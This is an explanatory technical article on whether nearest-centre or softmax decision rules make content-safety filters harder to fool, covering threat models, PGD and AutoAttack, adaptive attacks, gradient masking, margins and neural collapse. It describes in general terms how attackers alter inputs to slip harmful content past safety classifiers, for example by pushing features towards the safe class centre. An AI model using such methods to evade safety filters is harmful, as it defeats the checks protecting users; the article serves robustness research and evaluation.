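# Nearest-centre and softmax decision rules in content-safety filters: robustness to adversarial inputs

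## What is a content-safety filter's decision rule, and how is it attacked?

A content-safety filter is a classifier that decides whether a text or image may pass under a stated policy on harmful content. Operators use these filters to screen users' requests to chatbots, the chatbots' answers, and pictures uploaded to websites. Most current filters work in two stages. A neural network called the encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. A much simpler calculation, called the decision rule, then uses the feature vector to label the input safe or unsafe.

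The usual decision rule is a trained linear layer followed by a function called softmax. An alternative gives each class a centre, typically the average of its training examples, and assigns the input to the class with the nearest centre. People attack filters by altering a harmful text or picture until the filter labels it safe. Researchers call the altered version an adversarial input. Some researchers report that nearest-centre rules are harder to fool.

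### From input to verdict

To check a chatbot prompt, the filter first needs a feature vector for it. One option is a guard model, a separate network whose only job is moderation. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) instead use the chatbot's own language model as the encoder, taking the internal vectors it has already computed at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt. They put the added computation at less than 0.001% of what the model uses to read the prompt. An intermediate option is the 395-million-parameter encoder in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which reads the input once and runs about a hundred times faster than a guard that writes out its reasoning first. For pictures, the encoder is an image network that starts from pixel values, and everything after the feature vector works the same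 way.

Call the feature vector $h$. A softmax head stores a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for every class $k$, and computes a score (logit) for each:

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$$

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax always gives the highest probability to the class with the highest score, because the exponential function is increasing and all classes share the same denominator. It can still cause problems, because it shapes the gradients that both training and attacks follow.

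A two-class filter usually blocks an input when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ exceeds a threshold $t$, rather than simply choosing the class with the higher score. This condition is equivalent to $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} > \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. The unsafe score must therefore exceed the safe score by more than zero at $t = 0.5$, and by more than about 2.2 at $t = 0.9$.

The nearest-centre rule has no weights to train at this last step. It averages the feature vectors of each class's $N_k$ training examples and picks the closest average:

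$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} h_i^{(k)}, \qquad \text{label} = \arg\min_k \, d(h, \mu_k)$$

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used this rule on a deep encoder to learn new classes from a handful of examples. They fed the negative distances into softmax in place of scores, which yields probabilities, so an operator can set a threshold here as well. The distance $d$ is a choice. Ordinary Euclidean distance and its square put the boundary between classes in the same place, as *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) points out. Chrabąszcz and colleagues prefer the Mahalanobis distance,

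$$d_M(h, \mu_k) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. A step in a direction where the features vary a lot anyway then counts for less.

The decision rule can be chosen separately from the encoder. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* describes training the encoder first, freezing it, and then learning the centres. An engineer could likewise replace a working filter's softmax head with class centres. There is some reason to expect that this change, with the encoder left as it is, would have only a small effect on how easily an attacker can fool the filter. Snell and colleagues show that their rule with squared Euclidean distance is equivalent to a linear model, and *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020) argues conversely that a softmax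 network already assigns inputs to the nearest of certain centres.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can pass something harmful or block something harmless, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) measures this trade-off for guards that screen instructions to robots. It counts a run as a leak if the guard raised no flag and the robot model completed the task. With thresholds that flagged at most 2 of 71 harmless instructions, 50 to 90% of runs leaked at the level of implied harm that the guards recognised worst. With thresholds that flagged 7 of the 71, leaks fell to between 13 and 62%, but the guards also wrongly flagged up to 13 of 51 control instructions.

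A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* notes that production guards run at a small false-positive rate, so what matters is how much harmful content they catch at that rate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their filter triggers on about 1% of benign prompts. The false-positive rate depends heavily on the test set. The guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) has a rate of 4.00% on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless prompts that use alarming words, and 9.05% on the WildJailbreak benchmark, where it also misses 3.30% of the harmful prompts. The effect of the threshold also depends on the test set. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a model that scores prompts for harmfulness, the share of harmful prompts that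 got an answer stayed low across a wide range of thresholds on one benchmark but rose substantially on a harder one.

Whether blocking a request is an error depends on the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) counts some blocked requests that mention harmful procedures as false positives because the criterion under test permits them, though it acknowledges that many real services would reasonably block them.

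An attacker usually cares about only one kind of error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of malware detection, where defenders fear that a malicious program will be labelled benign but may not care if a benign one is labelled malicious. Similarly, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs the filter to miss it. Causing false alarms would serve a saboteur who wants to spoil the service for other users, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes separately as an availability attack. A filter that blocks everything is impossible to evade, so a robustness figure means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

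### What counts as an adversarial input

In the standard definition for images, the classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as class $c$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label and its distance from $x$ is at most a limit $\varepsilon$. Researchers mostly measure this distance with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

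The most common limit is $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Shifting all of them by 8 levels gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, far above the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 also used on CIFAR-10. Results under the two limits are therefore not comparable.

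*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises this setup. It argues that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot nearly all of the altered images, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits on the grounds that a classifier that fails under a small one will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, though passing does not guarantee robustness. The convention is still in use, for example in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which tests at 8/255.

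Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because an attacker can reword an entire request as long as the meaning survives. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, which must keep its malicious behaviour but need not resemble the original program. Text also comes in discrete units, whereas pixel values are continuous and, as NIST observes, gradient methods apply to them directly. A text filter can therefore be called robust only to a specified way of altering text. For example, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) appends harmless retrieved documents to a query and counts how often the guard's label flips. This measures stability rather than accuracy, since a flip may correct an earlier mistake.

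### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the replies, which can be only labels or can include probabilities. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who can't query the target freely can still try a transfer attack. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the attacker builds adversarial inputs against their own surrogate model and relies on the tendency of such inputs to work on other models too.

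White-box access permits the strongest attacks, so testing with it gives, in the words of *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), "the most accurate quantification of the robustness". Carlini and colleagues add that resisting white-box attacks implies resisting black-box ones, but not the reverse. Attackers probably lack white-box access to a filter that runs on a company's servers, but they have it for a guard model with published weights.

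Attacks differ in whether they use knowledge of the system. A static attack set is a fixed collection of adversarial inputs made without reference to the classifier under test. It is easy to run and repeat, but Carlini and colleagues consider tests of this kind "of very limited utility". An adaptive attack is designed to break the particular defence being tested. For example, an obvious adaptive attack on a nearest-centre rule would push the feature vector towards the centre of the safe class. A static set built against a softmax head contains no inputs designed to do this.

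Even attacks labelled "adaptive" can be inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They found that the original testers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

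### How an attack runs

The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the classifier gets the input more wrong, and then repeats one step:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient runs backwards from the loss through the decision rule and the encoder to the pixels, and gives the direction in which to change each pixel value. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount. $\text{Proj}_B$ then clips the result back into $B$, the set of images within the allowed distance of the original. (This is the $\ell_\infty$ version.)

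PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that testers don't have to make those choices. It runs four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences (the DLR loss) that doesn't change when all scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 random-search queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

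Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. It's an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, but they also invite adaptive attacks in case new defences over-adapt to the standard test. AutoAttack can't be used on a two-class content-safety filter without changes, because the DLR loss needs the third-highest class score and the targeted form in AutoAttack needs the fourth as well.

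### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The defence that has best withstood such testing is adversarial training. At each training step it attacks the current state of the model and then trains on the results:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, typically PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$. Because this training also changes the encoder, it is a much larger intervention than a new decision rule, and it is the baseline for judging one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The 98 models in that category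 average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation limit. For one adversarial-training method on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Many other defences have looked robust only because of gradient masking, in which gradients vanish or mislead, so that gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial inputs exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also list warning signs: random search or a query-only attack beats a white-box attack, one big step works better than many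 small ones, or a larger perturbation limit brings no more successes. The AutoAttack suite allows a similar check. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that the full suite found no adversarial inputs that its two PGD variants had missed, and interprets this as consistent with the absence of masking.

Masking can arise from the last step alone. When the correct class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all scores by a large constant causes this without changing any decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with scores that large. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% against the cross-entropy version of PGD, but only 40.22% against the full AutoAttack suite. A nearest-centre rule computes its scores from distances, so their scale can be very different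 from that of a linear layer's outputs. If PGD does worse after someone swaps the rule, an attack rebuilt for the new rule is needed to tell whether the filter has become harder to fool or PGD has merely lost its gradient.

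## When do nearest-centre and softmax rules decide differently?

The equivalence between the nearest-centre rule and a linear model comes from expanding the squared Euclidean distance:

$$\|h-\mu_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\mu_k^\top h + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which centre is nearest. Dropping it and dividing by $-2$ turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

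$$\arg\min_k \|h-\mu_k\|^2 = \arg\max_k \left(\mu_k^\top h - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2\right)$$

A nearest-centre rule that uses Euclidean distance is a linear head whose weights are the centres and whose biases are minus half their squared lengths. Snell and colleagues use twice these values, which gives the same labels but more extreme probabilities. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) also points out that a layer that computes squared distances to prototypes has the structure of an ordinary fully connected layer with a bias.

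Suppose a filter has two features, with a safe centre at (0,0) and an unsafe centre at (4,0). The input (1,3) has squared distances of 10 and 18 from these centres, so the filter labels it safe. Softmax over the negative squared distances depends only on their difference, 8, and gives a probability of 0.9997 for safe. The input (1,300) is about 300 units from both centres, but its squared distances also differ by 8, so it gets the same label with the same probability.

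With two classes, subtracting one score from the other shows that the rule labels an input unsafe when

$$(\mu_u-\mu_s)^\top\Big(h-\frac{\mu_u+\mu_s}{2}\Big) > 0$$

Statisticians call this a difference-of-means classifier. It measures how far the input lies along the line joining the two means and compares that position with the midpoint. The boundary is the perpendicular bisector of that line, here $x=2$. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the boundary to about $x=2.27$ but keeps it straight. If the softmax uses plain distances instead of squared ones, the boundary becomes a hyperbola at any threshold other than 0.5.

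### Turning a softmax head into a nearest-centre rule

The conversion also works in the other direction, under a mild condition. Start with a linear head with weights $w_k$ and biases $b_k$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights raises all scores by $v^\top h$, which changes no label. The shifted weights $w_k+v$ can serve as centres if each bias equals $-\tfrac12\|w_k+v\|^2$, up to a constant shared by all classes. Comparing every class with class 1 gives

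$$2(w_k-w_1)^\top v = \|w_1\|^2-\|w_k\|^2+2(b_1-b_k), \qquad k=2,\dots,K$$

These are $K-1$ linear equations for $v$. They have a solution if the differences $w_k-w_1$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. A two-class filter has one equation, which has a solution whenever the two weight vectors differ. The softmax head is then equivalent to a nearest-centre rule, and the centres can be any two points that mirror each other across its decision boundary.

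Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu prove a closely related theorem in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*. For heads without biases, they find centres that all lie at the same distance from the origin. To include biases, they add a constant feature, which gives the centres an extra dimension. The equations above keep the centres in the original space, but their distances from the origin need not be equal.

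The theorem assumes only that the number of features is at least $K-1$, but its proof also requires the weight differences to be linearly independent. Three classes with weights (−1,0), (0,0) and (1,0) satisfy the stated condition, yet no shift can place these three points at equal distance from the origin, because a straight line meets a circle at most twice. Trained heads with hundreds of features and a few classes will almost always have independent weight differences.

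The theorem's centres come from the head's weights and need not be the averages of the training examples. Hess and co-authors note that these centres can have negative coordinates. Many encoders end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their features may never come close to such a centre. An engineer who keeps the encoder but replaces its softmax head with class means changes where the centres lie, which also moves the boundaries.

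### Other distances and more centres

Cosine distance compares directions and ignores lengths. Its score is $\mu_k^\top h / (\|\mu_k\|\|h\|)$, and since $\|h\|$ is the same for every class, the rule is linear with unit-length centres as weights and no biases. It agrees with the Euclidean rule when all centres have the same length, but may disagree otherwise. Suppose the safe centre is (1,0) and the unsafe one is (3,3). Both rules label the input (2,2) unsafe. If the input is shrunk to (0.5,0.5), it is closer to the safe centre, so the Euclidean rule passes it, but the cosine rule still blocks it. An attacker therefore cannot change the cosine rule's decision by weakening all features in proportion. In few-shot image classification, however, Snell and colleagues found squared Euclidean distance substantially more accurate than cosine. They suspect this is because the mean is the point with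 the smallest total squared distance to a class's examples, a property that does not carry over to cosine distance.

The Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes is linear too. The quadratic term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels just as $\|h\|^2$ did. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives the remaining weights as $\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}$ and the biases as $-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, plus the logarithm of the class's frequency if the classes differ in size. Both the direction of the boundary and the labels can change. With the centres (0,0) and (4,0) and

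$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

the boundary tilts from $x=2$ to $x+y=2$. The input (1,3) now has a squared distance of 25 from the safe centre and 9 from the unsafe one, so the filter blocks it.

A trained linear head can learn exactly the shared-covariance Mahalanobis rule. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) restate a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe on the linear head that minimises squared error for fixed features and equally sized classes. Its weights are the centred class means multiplied by the inverse of the total covariance, which includes the spread between the classes. With two classes, including that spread changes the length of the difference between the two weight vectors but not its direction, so the head makes the same decisions as the Mahalanobis rule. Heads trained with cross-entropy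 generally learn a different rule.

Giving each class its own covariance matrix makes the boundary quadratic. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that comparing Mahalanobis distances alone is then incorrect, because the log-determinant of the covariance differs between classes and must be added to the squared distance. Suppose a filter uses a single feature, with safe inputs centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and unsafe ones centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 3. The filter passes values between about −2.67 and 1.67 and blocks everything else. Distances alone would give the narrower interval from −2 to 1. A safe region bounded on both sides is useful for a filter, and no linear head on the same feature can produce one. However, separate covariance matrices are harder to estimate. If a class has fewer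 examples than features, its covariance estimate has no inverse, whereas a shared matrix can pool the examples of all classes.

A filter with several centres per class can also produce decision boundaries that a two-class linear head cannot. If the unsafe centres are (−4,0) and (4,0) and the safe centre is (0,0), the filter passes only inputs with $x$ between −2 and 2. Replacing the two unsafe centres with their mean would fail completely, because that mean is (0,0), the same point as the safe centre. A moderation policy that puts unrelated kinds of harm in one class could cause a milder form of this problem. The engineer has to decide how to divide the examples among the centres, and Snell and colleagues mention earlier methods that do this in a separate clustering phase.

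### Margins in feature space

Where the two rules do have different boundaries, they also leave inputs with different margins. In feature space, the margin of a linear rule is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. For an input that the nearest-centre rule labels safe, this becomes

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\|h-\mu_u\|^2-\|h-\mu_s\|^2}{2\,\|\mu_u-\mu_s\|}$$

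With the safe centre at (0,0) and the unsafe centre at (4,0), the nearest-centre boundary is the line $x=2$. The input (1,3) has a margin, or distance from that boundary, of (18−10)/8 = 1. Suppose a trained softmax head on the same encoder has the boundary $x+y=5$ and passes inputs below it. Its margin for the same input is $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71. For the input (1,−3), the softmax margin is 4.95, while the nearest-centre margin is still 1.

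The line $x+y=5$ makes for easy arithmetic but would be a poor boundary, because the unsafe centre (4,0) lies on its safe side. A head could have this boundary only if it mislabelled some of the unsafe training examples. The line $2x+y=6$ puts each centre on its own side, and the pattern is the same:

| Boundary | Margin of (1,3) | Margin of (1,−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre, $x=2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
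| Trained head, $x+y=5$ | 0.71 | 4.95 |
| Trained head, $2x+y=6$ | 0.45 | 3.13 |

Neither rule has the larger margin everywhere. This is true even when their boundaries are parallel, because shifting a boundary to increase one class's margins reduces the other's by the same amount. For example, moving the centre rule's boundary from $x=2$ to $x=1.5$ raises the margin of the harmful input (3,0) from 1 to 1.5 but also causes more false positives. Margins on harmful inputs are therefore comparable only when the two rules have equal false-positive rates.

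In theory, a trained head can keep the closest training example further from the boundary than a nearest-centre rule does. Papyan and colleagues restate a theorem by Soudry and others about cross-entropy training of a linear head without biases, on fixed features that the head can separate. With two classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. A nearest-centre rule with two centres of equal length has no offset either, so its boundary cannot be further from the nearest training example than that of the fully trained head. This holds only in the limit of endless training and does not directly cover new inputs.

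### What the encoder adds

An attacker on an image filter changes pixels, not features, so the margin that counts is the one in input space. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, note that nobody can feasibly compute it exactly for a deep network. They approximate the scores $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two classes by straight lines around the input, which gives

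$$\text{margin}(x) \approx \frac{|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f_i(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is again $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks it is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who can shift every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ can change the score gap by about $\varepsilon$ times that sum.

For a nearest-centre rule, the gradient difference is $J(x)^\top(\mu_i-\mu_j)$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ measures how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. For a softmax head, $w_i-w_j$ replaces $\mu_i-\mu_j$. The decision rule sets a direction in feature space, and the encoder determines how easily changes to the pixels move the features in that direction.

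The rule with the larger margin in feature space can have the smaller margin in pixel space. For example, raising one pixel value by a unit might raise the first feature, $x$, by 10 and lower the second, $y$, by 9. Starting from (1,3), the centre rule's boundary $x=2$ is farther away in feature space than the trained boundary $x+y=5$. But an attacker who changes this pixel reaches the centre rule's boundary after a change of 0.1, while reaching the trained boundary takes a change of 1, because $x+y$ rises by only 1 per unit.

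Feature-space margins are even less comparable between encoders. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) observes that rescaling the features of a ReLU network can change all the distances to the boundary without changing any labels, so it normalises the margins. The input-space estimate avoids this problem because multiplying all scores by a constant changes its numerator and denominator by the same factor. However, the estimate is far too large for an encoder with vanishing gradients.

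Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2021), in *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, study a case simple enough to solve without an encoder. Two equally likely classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every coordinate. With no attacker, the nearest-centre rule is optimal. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the rule errs at least half the time once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\|\mu\|^2/\|\mu\|_1$. The margin formula gives the same threshold for an input at its class mean.

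The best rule against the worst-case attack is also linear, but it shrinks each coordinate of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and ignores coordinates smaller than $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1 and 99 coordinates of 0.1, the nearest-centre rule reaches 50% error at $\varepsilon\approx0.18$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the best rule uses only the large coordinate, which the attacker can reduce from 1 to 0.8 on average, and its error is still below 50%. Using class means as centres therefore does not in itself protect against attack, even in the setting that suits them best.

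### Neural collapse: when the two rules agree

Some networks bring their softmax head and their class means into line during training. Papyan and colleagues discovered this by training 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven datasets with equally large classes. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and observed four changes that they named neural collapse:

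- **NC1, variability collapse.** The feature vectors of each class's training examples shrink towards the class mean, so that the within-class covariance goes to zero.
- **NC2, equal spacing.** Measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes this is about 96 degrees.
- **NC3, self-duality.** The head's weight vectors become proportional to the centred class means $\mu_k-\mu_G$.
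- **NC4, nearest-centre decisions.** The head assigns each feature vector to the class with the nearest training mean.

Papyan and colleagues also prove that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 if the head is optimal for its features, either under squared error or in the maximum-margin sense. When the weights are proportional to the centred means (NC3), the head picks the class with the largest $(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top(h-\mu_G)$. Because the centred means have equal lengths, this is the class whose mean is nearest to $h$ (NC4). *NEO* (2025) adds that under collapse with balanced classes the biases are zero, so the head's scores reduce to lengths and cosines.

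NC2 always holds for a filter with two equally large classes, because the overall mean lies halfway between the class means. Measured from the overall mean, the class means are therefore equally long and point in opposite directions. This does not guarantee that the head's weight difference is parallel to the line between the means, or that its boundary crosses that line at the midpoint.

Collapse is much weaker on new data. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. It stayed well above zero on the test images for every combination of network and dataset they tried, and in some cases on the training images too. Increasing the training set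 from 12,500 to 50,000 images reduced the variance on test images but increased it on training images. They also argue that test features can't all coincide with the correct class's point in practice, since a network trained on ten examples would then contain a perfect classifier.

Papyan and colleagues measured NC4 on test images and found that disagreement between the head and the nearest-centre rule tended to zero. Once the head's weights and biases match the class means, the two rules have the same boundaries, so they agree on every feature vector, however scattered. If the match is only approximate, the boundaries differ slightly and the rules disagree on inputs whose features lie between them. Scattered test features are more likely to fall there than tightly clustered training features. An attacker can also push inputs there. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural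 Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that small adversarial changes break up the clusters of ordinarily trained networks.

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that collapse appears even when the training labels are random, so collapse does not show that a network has learned anything useful. It also removes the reason for having several centres per class, since a fully collapsed class has only one point to represent.

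How close ordinary training comes to collapse depends on the training setup. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training well beyond zero error, though the trend appears earlier. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that cross-entropy training with a penalty on large head weights can miss collapse altogether, because the network can enlarge its features and shrink the head's weights, which lowers the penalty without changing any score. Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) finds that with the strong augmentation now in common use, the lengths are roughly equal but the angles are not, and each class's features keep some spread.

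Content-safety filters that take their features from a chatbot's language model are even further from these conditions. Language models learn from huge text collections, often in less than one full pass, and Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one pass do not collapse on their training data. The engineer then typically fits a softmax head on the frozen features, with weights and biases of any size. There is little reason to expect such a head to agree with the class means, but an engineer can easily check with the matching rate that Su and colleagues use, which is the share of inputs on which the network and the nearest-centre rule give the same label. A rate near 100% on a filter's ordinary traffic would mean that swapping the rules changes almost no verdicts on that traffic.

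## Does changing only the decision rule make a trained network harder to fool?

Kai Wang argued in June 2026 that rules based on Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance are inherently harder to fool than the trained linear layer of a softmax head. If that is right, an engineer could make a trained network more robust just by swapping its head. There is some geometric reason to doubt this, since with one centre per class the swap only replaces one linear head with another. Wang supports the claim with a theoretical measure of sensitivity and experiments on image classifiers, but most of the experiments use a more elaborate rule than the plain nearest centre.

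### Relative sensitivity

Wang asks how much a small change in the feature vector alters one class's score, as a fraction of that score. Suppose an attack moves the feature vector from $h$ to $h+u$. For a linear score $w^\top h$, the relative change is

$$S_{\text{lin}} = \frac{|w^\top u|}{|w^\top h|} = \frac{\|u\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|h\|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $u$ and $w$, and $\theta$ the angle between $h$ and $w$. The length of $w$ cancels. For the distance to a centre $\mu$, the relative change is

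$$S_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\big|\,\|h+u-\mu\|-\|h-\mu\|\,\big|}{\|h-\mu\|} \le \frac{\|u\|}{\|h-\mu\|}$$

The bound is the triangle inequality: moving a point by $\|u\|$ cannot change its distance to anything by more than $\|u\|$.

The linear score is at least as sensitive as the distance can ever be when $S_{\text{lin}}$ reaches this bound, which happens when

$$|\cos\theta| \le |\cos\gamma|\,\frac{\|h-\mu\|}{\|h\|}$$

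The centre $\mu$ lies somewhere on a line through the origin, and $h$ can't be closer to $\mu$ than it is to that line. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\mu$, the distance to the line is $\|h\|\sin\varphi$. This gives Wang's sufficient condition, which no longer mentions any lengths:

$$|\cos\theta| \le |\cos\gamma|\,\sin\varphi$$

The next step uses the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the density of the angle $\theta$ between them is proportional to $\sin^{d-2}\theta$, and $\cos\theta$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.044 with 512 features. So $\cos\theta$ is usually tiny, $\sin\varphi$ is almost 1, and the condition holds easily. If $|\cos\gamma|$ is 0.1, for example, it holds about 98% of the time. Wang repeats the calculation with an "empirical" distribution of the angles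 in place of the random one.

Whether the condition holds depends largely on $\gamma$. If the feature change $u$ also pointed in a random direction, $\cos\gamma$ would be as small as $\cos\theta$, and the condition would hold only about half the time. Wang's argument therefore depends on the attacker pushing along the weight vector. This is a fair assumption, because an attacker will push in whatever direction works.

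### Why the measure is not a margin

A more serious problem is that relative sensitivity can change while every decision stays the same. In the earlier filter, with a safe centre at (0,0) and an unsafe centre at (4,0), an attacker moves the features of the input (1,3) by 0.5 towards the boundary, to (1.5,3). The distance to the unsafe centre falls from 4.24 to 3.91, a change of 8%. If the same rule is written as a linear head, the unsafe score is $4x-8$, which goes from −4 to −2, a change of 50%. Wang's condition is met (0.32 is less than 0.95), and by this measure the linear version is about six times as sensitive. But the two versions are the same classifier, with the same boundary at $x=2$, and in both the attacker has used half of the margin of 1.

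Adding 100 to both scores of the linear version changes no label either. The unsafe score now goes from 96 to 98, a change of 2%, and the linear version looks about four times *less* sensitive than the distance. Because an irrelevant constant can raise or lower this percentage, we can't use it to judge which rule is harder to fool. The first-order margin estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses differences between scores, and any shared constant cancels.

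The large numbers come from dividing by scores near zero. A feature vector has a score near zero for any class whose weight vector is nearly perpendicular to it, and these are mostly the wrong classes. If the right class scores 10 and a wrong one scores 0.1, a change that raises the wrong score to 0.6 multiplies it by six but leaves it 9.4 short of the right score. Wang suggests that disturbances from the many unrelated classes together add to the danger for correct predictions. But the label changes only if some wrong class outscores the right one, and the relative measure doesn't record how far each wrong class is from doing so.

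Wang's analysis covers only individual scores, and Wang calls its quantitative effect on the overall prediction, "particularly the top-confidence class", an open question. The theory therefore motivates the experiments but does not provide a result about robustness.

The argument is also weaker when there are few classes. With a thousand classes, a typical input is unrelated to almost all of them, but in a filter with two equally large classes, a typical input, measured from the overall mean, tends to point towards one class mean and away from the other.

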